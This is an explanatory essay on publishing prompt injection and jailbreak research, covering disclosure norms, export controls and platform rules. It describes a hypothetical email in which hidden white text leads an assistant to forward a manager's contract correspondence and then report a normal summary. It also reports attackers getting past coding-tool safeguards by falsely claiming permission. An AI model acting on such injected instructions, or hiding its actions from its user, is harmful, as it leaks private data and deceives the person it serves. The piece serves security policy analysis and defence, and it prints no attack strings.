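# Publishing prompt injection and jailbreak research: export controls, disclosure norms and platform rules

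## What does it mean to publish an attack on an AI system?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, as do a growing number of assistants that read documents, browse the web and send messages for their users. Developers train the models to refuse some requests and add filters to catch others. A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to produce what these safeguards should block. A prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. Both consist of words, so anyone who can write can try one, and a working example usually fits in an email or an appendix.

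Whoever finds an attack on an AI system must decide what to publish. An example that helps a company fix its product may also help someone abuse it. Researchers who study ordinary software have faced this problem for decades, and many of the rules that now affect AI developed in that field: coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes later; export controls, which require a government license to send certain technology abroad; and the terms that companies, conferences and hosting sites set for themselves. How these rules apply depends on exactly what someone publishes, because "an attack" can mean anything from one line in a security notice to a program that generates thousands of attacks.

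### Why words are enough

Suppose a manager uses an AI assistant that can read her inbox and send email on her behalf. One morning she asks it to summarize the messages that came in overnight. One of them is a sales pitch from a stranger, with an instruction to the assistant hidden in white type on a white background. The instruction is to send her correspondence about a certain contract to an outside address. If the attack works, the assistant sends the copies and then gives her an ordinary summary.

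The attack can work because the model receives all its material as a single sequence of text. The software starts with standing instructions from the company that built the assistant, then adds the manager's request and the text of each email. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that inside the model there are no data and no instructions, only the next token, which is the next word or piece of a word that the model predicts.

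Prompt injection exploits an old security flaw, the mixing of data and commands in one channel. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) describes a telephone network that carried voices and control commands on the same channel, so a caller could whistle commands into the receiver. AT&T fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form, has a similar fix. Programmers can write the query so that the database never reads the form's contents as a command. David C agrees that the attacks are similar but thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect the same kind of fix. A language model has no second channel for commands, and prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

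Developers label the parts of the sequence so that a model can in principle distinguish its operator's words from those of a web page or an email, but the labels are weak. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that the passage's style affects this more than its label does. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where confusion about the source was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

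Some researchers think that even "instructions hidden in data" is too narrow a description. Suppose the stranger's email contains no command, but falsely states that the manager's department head has approved the release of the contract file. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, point out that the right response depends on whether the statement is true. An assistant that ignores every such claim will also ignore genuine approvals. They tested two existing filters on similar emails, and the filters scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. They argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop all such attacks without also blocking some legitimate requests. The argument assumes that the assistant cannot check the claim. An assistant could avoid the problem by writing to the department head and waiting for an answer, but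 it would save the manager less time.

Two public contests give some idea of how often the email attack would succeed. For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a simulated email assistant and invited people to attack it. Fewer than 1% of entries turned up among the emails the assistant retrieved, got past the defenses and triggered the right action with the right details. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. These contestants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their text, which a real attacker rarely can, and the organizers had the vendors' extra filters switched off where possible. But an office assistant may read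 thousands of messages from strangers, and the sender of a mass mailing needs only a few successes.

Prompt injection is also a danger outside the laboratory. Microsoft has issued an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, CVE-2025-32711, for an email-based injection against its Copilot assistant. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda reported phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). Ten days later, *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* (Boero, 2026) reported, based on interviews with five experts at a French security conference, that even the best models could not yet fend off such attacks.

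### Who attacks, who suffers and who can repair it

The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The confusion matters for publication because the two attacks have different victims, and researchers have to report them to different people.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. For example, the manager herself might coax the assistant into drafting the kind of fraudulent letter its developer trained it to refuse. This doesn't harm her, but it may harm the people who receive the letter. The developer of the underlying model can do the most about it, by retraining the model, adding a classifier (a smaller AI system that labels text as allowed or blocked) or closing her account.

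A direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it targets the instructions of whoever runs the application. For example, a junior employee might talk an assistant into opening colleagues' mailboxes when the operator has told it never to do so. This harms both the operator and the colleagues. The operator can prevent it without changing the model by denying the assistant access to any mailbox that this employee could not open personally. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, groups jailbreaks and direct injections together as "direct prompting attacks", and a single input can be both.

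The hidden text in the sales pitch is an indirect prompt injection, which means that the attacker places it in material the system reads while working. The attacker never has to use the assistant, only to control something it will read, and NIST notes that the victim is often the system's own user. Closing an account is no remedy because the attacker doesn't have one. The model's developer can train it to give less weight to text from outside. The maker of the assistant can limit what it is able to do, and David C recommends that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party would get. Nobody would let a random correspondent forward the manager's mail, so an assistant reading that correspondent's message should not be able to forward it either. The rule is sound, but it makes the assistant much less useful.

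A report on the email flaw therefore has several proper recipients. One company made the model, another may have built the assistant, and others may sell products that use the same model to read email from strangers. Coordinated disclosure is simplest when one vendor can supply one fix, but this flaw has no single fix and no single vendor responsible for it.

### Levels of published detail

A researcher who has found the attack on the manager's assistant can publish anything from a brief warning to a ready-to-use attack. Each added level of detail serves three kinds of reader differently.

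| What she publishes | For a defender | For someone replicating the work | For an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists: the assistant can send mail its user never asked for | A reason to cut its permissions or switch it off | Nothing to test yet | A target worth probing |
| The class of attack: indirect prompt injection through incoming mail | Which entrance to guard, and which other products share it | The kind of set-up to build | The entrance |
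| The technique: an account in words of why the model acts on the message | Enough to write tests and train a filter | Enough to write similar messages and compare results | A method, with the writing still to do |
| A template: the message with blanks for the target and the action | Many variants to test against | Close copies of the original | A form to fill in |
| The attack string: the exact text | Proof that the flaw is real, and a check on the fix | The same input as in the original experiment | Something to paste, for as long as it works |
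| An automated tool that writes and revises messages until one succeeds | A way to retest every new version | The whole procedure, failures included | Fresh strings after each fix, with little skill needed |
| The harmful output: the forwarded mail, or a record of it | A measure of how serious the flaw is | A check on how she scored success | Private data in this case; in a jailbreak, possibly everything the attacker wanted |

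All of this material is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. (Export law uses the term more specifically, for things with both civilian and military uses.) Hardly anything in the table helps only one side, so the label alone settles very little. It is more useful to ask how much each further level adds, and for whom.

Turning a technique into a working attack string used to take a fair amount of labor, but AI has reduced it. After their contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model sort successful entries into 12 families of technique, then gave a model a prompt based on that list to write 500 new attacks. Of these, 90 (18%) worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) against the larger GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the failures or tuned the texts to their targets, so these rates are closer to a lower bound than an upper bound. A researcher who describes her technique in full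 and withholds only the string slows attackers down, by an amount that depends heavily on the model under attack, but does not keep the attack secret.

Templates deserve more caution than their place in the middle of the table suggests, because one template can work against many systems, while a string written for the manager's assistant may be useless against her neighbor's. Dziemian and colleagues found a template that, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models. Their paper describes its templates only in outline, "to prevent misuse".

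Exact strings matter most to people who want to check the work, but even for them a string is of limited use. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Someone who tries the researcher's email once and sees nothing happen has therefore learned little about whether her claim is true. Checking the work also depends on the surrounding system. One of the defenses in the *LLMail-Inject* contest was a Microsoft product that the organizers could not release, so they published its verdict on every entry instead. Readers can recompute the reported results from those verdicts, but they cannot rebuild the full set of defenses.

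The two teams made nearly opposite choices about releasing attack strings. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledged a "clear dual-use risk" and released all 208,095 distinct prompts they had collected, along with most of the defenses. Dziemian and colleagues gave different readers different amounts of material. They publicly released their testing kit without its attack strings, plus 95 attacks on an open model, all of which had failed against every closed model. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States got the full set.

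*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing their own attack tools, so it is less clear than it once was that publishing a tool gives them something they lack. One more tool adds less when others already exist, though a good free one could still help people who can't build or buy their own.

The harmful output, at the bottom of the table, does not really belong on the same scale. In the email case it is evidence that the attack worked, and the researcher can blank out the private parts. In a jailbreak it may be what the safeguard exists to hold back, and a reader who finds dangerous instructions in an appendix does not need the jailbreak to get them. Yet nobody can judge how serious a jailbreak is without some account of the output. Anthropic, which makes Claude, notes that some jailbreaks unblock only minor misbehavior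 while others open up a wide range of harmful outputs, and that developers and governments have no agreed scale for describing the difference. In June 2026 a dispute over a jailbreak of its Fable 5 model was largely about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said in a statement, quoted in Willison (2026), that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could also find.

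### Who has a say

The researcher makes the first choice, and it is the hardest one to reverse, since a string that has circulated online will stay there.

The company whose product is at fault can ask the researcher to delay publication, pay her for the report, or point to the terms of use she accepted when she opened her account. Its employees may also take part in the research. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper by Dziemian and colleagues, and Microsoft staff helped organize *LLMail-Inject*. Working together gives researchers models and data they could not otherwise get, and it involves the company in the decision about release from the start.

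Conferences can decline a paper or ask for cuts before they accept it. Hosting platforms get involved later and can act faster. Both contest teams put material on GitHub and Hugging Face, where researchers share code and data, and either site could take it down.

The state receives attack data through its AI institutes, whose staff helped to write one of the papers above, and it can also impose bans. After officials learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls this the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model. The order applied to the company and its users, not to the jailbreak report. Even so, a researcher who is about to report a flaw in an email assistant now has to consider that the report might lead to government restrictions on the product.

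That kind of worry can produce a chilling effect, in which people abandon lawful work or speech because they fear a penalty or cannot tell where a rule ends. The researcher might cut the technique from her paper even though no law forbids publishing it, or leave a second company's assistant untested because she cannot understand the company's terms. Neither decision leaves much of a record, so claims of a chilling effect are hard to support with measurements.

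## Does publishing attack examples help attackers or defenders more?

On November 24, 2025, two security specialists published opposite answers to this question. Disesdi Susanna Cox, who writes a newsletter on AI security, argued in *AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem* that publishing successful prompts makes everyone less safe. (A red team attacks a system at its owner's request to find weaknesses. OPSEC, or operational security, means keeping useful details from an adversary.) Daniel Miessler's *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (2025) quoted much of Cox's post and disagreed with nearly all of it.

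### The dispute between Cox and Miessler

As Miessler quotes it, Cox's argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can patch the weakness that a successful prompt exploits.
2. A company that hardens its system against one prompt, or even 50,000, leaves a nearly infinite number of variants that still work.
3. An attacker who has one published prompt can keep changing it until a version gets through.
4. Red teams post libraries of their test prompts on the open internet, where attackers can use them against the red teams' own clients.

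Cox concludes that a published prompt doesn't help defenders and gives attackers a head start. Miessler restates the argument in what he considers its best form, comparing prompt injection strings to zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that have no patch yet. Security researchers already agree that nobody should publish a zero-day exploit immediately, so if the comparison holds, nobody should publish attack strings immediately either.

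Miessler disagrees with the objection that publishing attack strings would help attackers. He compares the strings to Metasploit, a public toolkit of ready-made software exploits, which critics also said would help attackers. He accepts that no defense will stop every variant, but argues that one that stops 50 to 90% of attacks still greatly reduces risk, and that defenders need to know how attacks work to build it. He adds that serious attackers have long known how to write software that combines and revises attack strings automatically. He says that he and his friends in the business may publish a technique or a category, but withhold the strings that worked against a customer.

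That testimony comes from one circle of professionals, and it only partly answers Cox, who objects to publishing any prompts that a red team uses for testing. Dziemian and colleagues found that templates can carry over from one model to another, so a prompt never used on a client's system might still work against it. Miessler also mentions an inquiry by his own AI system, which gave mixed results that leaned toward publication helping defenders. The inquiry adds little because the system's agents debated the arguments and measured no attacks.

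Despite their tone, the two agree that the weakness has no complete fix and that attackers can easily automate their work. They disagree about how much a partial fix is worth and how much attackers can still learn from publications, and there is some evidence on both points.

### How far a fix reaches beyond the published prompt

Cox supports the claim about endless variants with a 2025 paper written with Niklas Bunzel, *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, which discusses neural networks that classify images. An attacker makes small changes to a picture so that the network mislabels it, and an attack developed on one network often works on another. Cox and Bunzel cite earlier research in which such transferable attacks filled a continuous region of about 25 dimensions. They conclude that complete test coverage is infeasible because nobody can test every point in such a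 region.

The same is probably true of prompts, since anyone can reword a sentence in countless ways. But the argument shows only that testers cannot find every attack, not how many attacks a given defense stops. A filter can stop most attacks even if the number of possible attacks is infinite. Cox and Bunzel themselves recommend partial testing because it covers more attacks and makes attackers work harder, and Miessler says something similar about partial defenses.

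The game Tensor Trust provides data on this question. Each player protects a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model and attacks other players' accounts by submitting text. Players can read the full text of every attack on their own account, including those that succeeded. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines what players did with this information, using all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024.

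The account's owner came back within a week after only 27% of the 12,531 break-ins. Of those who returned, 78% changed their defense. Close rewordings of the original attack succeeded against the account 52% of the time before the change and 22% afterwards. Some of this drop might have happened anyway, so Chen and colleagues also compared it with how the same attacks did against other players over the same days. By this measure, changing the defense lowered the success rate by 24.5 percentage points.

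A player who saw one working prompt gained some protection against its variants, but less against those further from the original. The success rate of the exact text that had caused the break-in fell by 47.4 points relative to other defenders, compared with 16.5 points for a looser grouping that counted more distant rewordings as the same attack. Cox is right that hardening against a known prompt leaves many others open, but wrong that it achieves nothing. These estimates rest on fairly few cases (203 break-ins for the main one), and players chose when to change their defenses.

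MLCommons, a consortium that builds tests for AI systems, is concerned about the same weakness. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends against releasing exact attack prompts, partly because developers may tune their systems to the known examples without making them more robust in general. It recommends instead telling developers how the failure works and which safety property it affects, while withholding the test prompts. That would deprive defenders of the material on which the Tensor Trust players improved most, although those improvements were also the least meaningful.

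### Do people copy attacks that they can read?

Tensor Trust also shows how attackers use the same information, because its players both attacked and defended. Within a week of a successful attack on their account, players used the same text against someone else in 10.0% of cases. Chen and colleagues compared this with texts that were circulating among similar players at the same time but had not reached that player. Players used those in 0.03% of cases. Of the reuse within two weeks, 81% happened within the first day.

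Texts that an attacker had received before first using them also worked more often, succeeding 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to try. They made up 8.9% of the attacks in the analysis but 23.2% of the successful ones. After reading an attack, a player could protect only one account by repairing its defense, but could copy the attack and use it on everyone else's.

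Players were selective about what they copied. They reused only 1.0% of attacks that the game scored as failures even though the reply began as if the attack had worked, and 0.72% of plain failures. This matters for research papers, which usually print a success rate next to each attack. The rate is meant for other scientists, but a would-be attacker can also use it to choose which texts to copy.

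However, seeing an attack rarely turned players into attackers. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only six made their first attack with a text they had received. Receiving a successful text rather than a failed one raised the chance of reuse by 0.4 percentage points among players who had made no attacks in the preceding week, and by 17.4 points among those who had made 50 or more. If the pattern holds elsewhere, published attack texts mostly make existing attackers more effective.

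The finding may not hold elsewhere. The game rewarded attacks and punished nobody for them, its models date from 2023, and its players saw attacks made against them, which differs somewhat from reading about attacks in a paper. Chen and colleagues suggest that security tools could describe a technique without showing its text, or show the text only after the owner has changed the defense. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test and warn that it may slow repairs.

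### What criminals already know

Criminals' own records give some support to Miessler's claim that attackers have little to learn. *Keep going bro you've got this*, a 2026 report by Cisco's threat research group Talos, draws on logs of prompts that attackers typed into AI coding tools and left behind on computers. Talos found no sophisticated tricks for getting past the models' safeguards. Most of the time the attacker simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. One attacker who was refused switched to an uncensored model, and attackers who can do either of these things have no use for published jailbreaks.

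But they don't much resemble the attackers Miessler describes, who build automated engines because they know the field. Some of them could barely program. They didn't need published jailbreaks because a simple lie could get past the safeguards. As companies strengthen those safeguards, a working string someone else wrote may become more useful to them. Talos could also study only attackers careless enough to leave logs.

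There is little direct evidence on whether attackers use published prompts. The logs concern people who used AI to help them attack ordinary targets, so they are little help in studying prompt injections against other people's assistants. Underhill reported that some criminals now build their own injection tools, but it is unclear where they got the first ideas. More often, nobody would know that an attack had happened. In mbgsec's *First Public Confirmation of Threat Actors Targeting AI Systems* (2026), a security researcher describes spending a year asking people whether they would notice an attack on their organization's AI systems. The answer was almost always no. The survey was informal, but it is a good reason not to treat a shortage of reported cases as proof that attackers ignore published prompts.

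Talos did find a clear case of an attacker reusing published research on ordinary software. The attacker had an AI system gather public research on React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, and expand published demonstration code into a program for stealing passwords and access keys. One output folder held 3,048 source files. Talos judged the attacker to be a novice-to-intermediate software developer and saw no sign of original research into the flaw. The attacker probably could not have produced the program without the published work and an AI system to make up for missing skills.

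### The record from ordinary software

One common argument for publishing software flaws is that it embarrasses vendors into fixing them. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure did speed up patches. At any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch once the flaw was public.

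The result is less certain than it sounds. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed the team's data from 2001 to 2003 and found that publicly disclosed flaws had stayed open longer than privately reported ones. A plausible explanation, according to the blog, is that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blog concludes that patches took about 35% longer under private disclosure, or 63% in a later version of the model.

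The blog calls its first model very poor, but a more serious problem is how to interpret the signs of the coefficients. In this type of model, a positive coefficient normally means that the patch arrives sooner, and the coefficients for private disclosure are positive on average. The coefficient for severity is also positive, and the blog says that vendors fix severe flaws first, which is consistent only if positive means sooner. On that reading, the adjusted figures favor private disclosure, as the raw ones did. The two analyses of these data therefore seem to disagree about the direction of the effect, and a researcher deciding what to do with a jailbreak should not put much weight on either.

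Cox has since relied on the argument from pressure. In May 2026, Cox published a testing method in *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution* and acknowledged that it was "also an adversarial tool". Cox wrote that the heads of AI security companies had ignored more than a year of warnings, so "publishing was my only way forward". This isn't quite a reversal, because the 2025 complaint was about lists of prompts, and Cox has now released a method without its code. But if attackers can work from a single prompt, they can presumably work from a method too.

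Evidence about attacks is mixed. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş as finding that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure. The increase starts from a low base because few attackers use a flaw while it is secret. It is also not typical of flaws that companies disclose. Attackers were exploiting about 1.4% of the flaws disclosed by the large American firms in Mosk's study within a month. Most flaws attract no recorded attacks, while a handful attract a great many.

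Mosk's own study looks at a sudden rise in disclosure. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave 13 large US firms early access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The firms then disclosed more than twice as many flaws as before, relative to Chinese technology firms without access. The number of exploited flaws did not change, although it should have risen if each disclosure had given attackers a useful lead. The share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. Mosk suggests that the firms were now finding flaws that attackers had not yet discovered.

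The comparison is imperfect, because Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules and Anthropic chose which firms got the model. A larger problem with applying the result to attack prompts is that it mostly concerns flaws that companies found in their own products and could fix promptly. The public record of such a flaw gives its severity, its type and who found it, and turning that into an attack takes skill and time. An attack prompt can be used as published, and the weakness it exploits may have no full patch. Mosk's result is reassuring about announcing flaws in general terms alongside a fix, but it does not show that publishing working attacks on unfixed systems is safe.

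The case for publishing prompts is stronger in one way than the case for publishing software flaws, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter for every customer at once. Customers have to install a software patch themselves, and Mosk could not observe whether they did. A company cannot add a filter for everyone using an open-weight model, which people download and run themselves.

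### What withholding code still achieves

Security researchers often compromise by publishing a technique but withholding the code. For a long time this gave defenders extra time to respond. Patrick Fussell, who leads a team of professional attackers at IBM, writes in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that six years ago an inexperienced attacker who read about a technique still had to set up a laboratory, debug failures and practice.

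Fussell thought that sharing attack research among professionals usually did more good than harm. He recalls that when the open culture worked at its best, one person described a technique, another built a tool and a third worked out how to detect it. He also recalls that intruders working for governments took up Mimikatz, a public attack tool, almost immediately. He now doubts that the good will keep outweighing the harm, because AI models learn from published research and help people with little skill put it into practice.

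For jailbreaks, the delay has already become very short. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) and *Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describe systems that turned published attack papers into runnable tests. The *Jailbreak Foundry* system took about half an hour per paper on average, and in 8 of 30 cases it did so without the original code.

If a paper describes its procedure completely, an attacker can rebuild a withheld program in perhaps half an hour, for some computing charges. An honest researcher who wants to check the results needs about the same time and money. Withholding the program still helps somewhat against people who would paste a finished program but not assemble one, though their number shrinks as assembling it gets easier. A team that wants to slow attackers down also has to consider the text of the paper, including its templates and settings,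 because the code can be rebuilt from them. Wu and colleagues' system did worse with only the opening of a paper than with excerpts from its beginning, middle and end, so the later details matter. But leaving those details out also makes a paper harder to check and less useful to defenders.

Defenders can use the same systems to test a product against a new attack on the day the paper appears, when they might once have waited weeks for an engineer to rebuild the attack by hand. But this isn't a clear gain for defenders, because after testing they still have to design a defense, check that it doesn't block legitimate requests and put it into service. An attacker can use the attack as soon as it works.

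Fussell expects the most advanced work to move into invitation-only groups. He admits that newcomers will then find it harder to learn, and that security teams that built their detection on public research will have to find private partners. This mainly hurts defenders without the right connections, while attackers who can already develop their own methods lose little.

### An illustrative count over 180 days

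The balance between these effects depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, but simple arithmetic shows which matter most. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, presents a full model in which a planner decides how long a vendor gets before a flaw becomes public, and that decision affects how quickly and how well the vendor patches it. The version below is far simpler and uses illustrative numbers, not estimates.

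Suppose every attacker who knows of a flaw makes one attempt a day for 180 days, and each attempt succeeds until the company fixes the flaw. If the researcher who found it stays silent, the number of attackers doesn't change and the company doesn't fix it. If she publishes, 50 attackers know of the flaw from the first day, and the company fixes it after 20 days.

| Attackers who already know | Effect of the fix | Successful attacks without publication | Successful attacks with publication |
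|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stops every attack | 10 × 180 = 1,800 | 50 × 20 = 1,000 |
| 10 | Stops half | 10 × 180 = 1,800 | (50 × 20) + (50 × 160 × ½) = 5,000 |
| 40 | Stops half | 40 × 180 = 7,200 | (50 × 20) + (50 × 160 × ½) = 5,000 |

If the company can fix the flaw completely, publication prevents 800 attacks, even though it multiplies the number of attackers by five. If the fix stops only half of the attempts, publication nearly triples the total number of attacks. But if 40 attackers already knew of the flaw, publication reduces attacks even with this partial fix, because it adds only ten attackers and the fix hinders all 50. Whether publication helps therefore depends on how much of the problem the company can fix and how many attackers already know about it.

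The break-even points are more demanding than Miessler's argument suggests. If ten of the 50 attackers already know the attack, the fix has to stop 90% of attempts for publishing to do as well as staying silent, and 90% is the top of the range he calls a significant reduction in risk. If the fix stops half, at least 28 attackers must already know. After Tensor Trust players changed their defenses, close variants succeeded about 42% as often as before. At that rate, about 25 attackers would need to know. Even a complete fix has to arrive within 36 days if only ten attackers knew. For software flaws that attackers are already exploiting, Mosk cites a median of 9 days from detection to patch, but a mean of 34.

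Cox's conclusion follows if few attackers know about an attack and the fix is poor, and Miessler's follows if knowledge is already widespread. Both situations occur. The people in Talos's logs needed no published jailbreak to get past weak safeguards, so publishing another would have changed little for them. Publishing a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, could help attackers more if it defeats a well-defended model and only its discoverer has it.

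The model counts every success equally, although one attack may produce a rude poem and another may empty a mailbox. It assumes that attackers make only one attempt a day and never revise a string after the fix, although Cox expects them to revise. It also assumes that a secret stays with the same ten people for six months, when others may find the flaw independently. The jump from 10 attackers to 50 may be too large if, as in Tensor Trust, publication mostly gives better material to people who were already attacking by other means. The model also leaves out what other companies learn from the paper and any defenses that researchers build on it after day 180.

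The most important option it leaves out is a private report. If the researcher tells only the company, and the company responds as it would have to publication, the totals in the three cases fall to 200, 1,000 and 4,000. That is better than silence in every case and never worse than publishing. The advantage disappears if the company ignores the report, as Cox says AI security companies did.

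## What did the Wassenaar intrusion-software controls do to security research?

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 governments that coordinate their export controls, agreed on rules that made it doubtful whether people who study flaws in ordinary software were free to report them privately. The governments wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive regimes, but one item on their new list also covered the know-how behind exploits, the programs that researchers write to prove that a flaw is real. The members added an exemption for reporting flaws four years later. Critics predicted a great deal of damage to research in the meantime, but there are only a few recorded cases of anyone giving up an activity because of the rules.

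### A list aimed at spyware

The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996. Its members keep common lists of weapons and dual-use items, which they change by consensus at a meeting each December. Nothing on a list has legal force until a government writes it into national law, and each government decides which licenses to grant. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, contrast this with the group's Cold War predecessor, whose members could review or veto each other's sales in advance.

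The 2013 additions grew out of the Arab uprisings of 2011, when reports showed that Western companies had supplied surveillance tools to governments in the region. As Hinck (2018) recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, human rights organizations sued a French company over equipment for Libya that activists said had enabled torture. In Britain, Privacy International and other groups pressed the government to restrict software that let such regimes intercept email and webcam images. The British and French governments then negotiated two new entries on the dual-use list. One, which has caused relatively little argument, covers systems that analyze internet traffic on a national scale. The other covers "intrusion software".

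Just Security, a website on law and national security, reported that the negotiators had in mind products like FinFisher, which its owner marketed to secret police as a way to plant spyware on a target's computer through flaws in how programs update themselves. Campaigners saw the new entries as a start. A year later, in Amnesty International's *An Open Letter to the Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2014), a coalition of organizations still urged all 41 governments to act against the spread of surveillance technology.

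### How the list reached exploit research

To count as intrusion software, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing, which confines a program so that it cannot affect the rest of the device. It must also extract data, change data or alter the normal running of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy protection and software for tracking lost devices.

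The members put items related to intrusion software on the list, but not the software itself. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, written soon after the agreement, reports that, according to people involved in the drafting, the members left it off because a control on malicious software would have stopped researchers and antivirus companies from sending each other samples.

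| What the list covers | At a spyware company | In a research laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software | The console from which police infect a phone and collect its messages | A program that generates exploits automatically for testing |
| Software specially designed to develop or produce those systems | The company's own build tools | The tools used to make that program |
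| Technology for developing intrusion software | Design notes for the spyware | An unpublished account of how to get an exploit past a phone's protections |

In export law "technology" means technical information, so the last row can include an email. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in the browser of a phone made in South Korea. To show that it matters, she writes an exploit that escapes the browser's sandbox and runs a harmless program of her choice. Her exploit passes both tests, so it is intrusion software. She can send the manufacturer the file, because the members kept intrusion software itself off the list so that researchers could share it. But the engineers will also want to know how she did it, and her explanation is arguably technology for developing intrusion software, which is on the list.

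The list exempts technology in the public domain and basic scientific research. The Boston researcher therefore needs no license for an explanation that anyone can read online, but might need one to send the same explanation to the manufacturer in a confidential email. This made the control most restrictive for the private exchanges that coordinated disclosure depends on.

According to Privacy International, the drafters thought the controls would cover neither zero-day exploits nor vulnerability reports, because an item had to be "specially designed" to create, deliver or direct intrusion software. Privacy International conceded that most countries had no definition of "specially designed". Just Security accepted that the drafters intended these limits but doubted that their wording achieved them. It asked whether a security auditor's hidden program differs from the tool that installs it,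 and whether a single line of code ordering the installation would count as a controlled item.

In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software...*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) raised the more basic objection that altering the normal running of a program is an everyday technique in software engineering. Microsoft's Detours library does it so that programmers can patch and monitor software while it runs, and the first personal firewall for Windows did it to install itself. They also thought the exemption for samples missed how researchers now work. People who look for flaws increasingly exchange programs that find flaws and write exploits automatically, and the list covered such programs.

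Ruohonen and Kimppa add that the definition is also too narrow, because attackers can exploit many flaws without supplying any outside instructions.

Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, roughly, software that sends out people's data without their informed permission. Spyware has to do this and the Boston researcher's exploit does not, so the proposal fits the purpose of the controls much better. The argument would then have been about what counts as informed permission, which is also a difficult question, but one that privacy regulators already handle. The Wassenaar members kept the concept of intrusion.

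### The US proposal of May 2015

On May 20, 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export licensing at the US Commerce Department, published its plan for adopting the controls in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The plan settled the main ambiguity as researchers had feared. Controlled technology would include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers", and controlled systems would include products for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own network.

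The proposal required a license for every destination except Canada and removed nearly all the standing exceptions that exporters of security products relied on. Applicants might have to hand over source code if asked. The bureau promised to review some exports favorably, including those to business partners in certain allied countries who were already under contract to a US company. But it would normally refuse a license for anything with zero-day capabilities or a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence.

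Under these terms the Boston researcher would have needed a license before explaining her exploit to the manufacturer. Without a contract, she could not have counted on favorable review. The flaw she found had no patch yet, so the policy of refusing licenses for zero-days might also have applied to her. If so, licenses would have been hardest to get for the reports that manufacturers most need.

US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export." Four members of Congress raised this issue in a July 2015 letter to the bureau, which SecurityWeek later quoted. Companies often receive reports of flaws at a shared email address, so the sender cannot know who will read them. A researcher in Boston who reported a flaw to a company in California might export her findings without realizing it if one of the engineers who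 read her report was a foreign national.

The bureau said that it did not know what impact the rule would have, and it asked the public whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research. Rules of this kind are exempt from the usual consultation requirement, so the bureau could have made the proposal law without giving researchers any formal chance to object.

The bureau received almost 300 comments and sorted the complaints into three groups in *Information Security Controls* (2021). Commenters said that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that licensing would burden legitimate transactions, and that the control on technology could cripple legitimate research. Critics included Google, Symantec, FireEye and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

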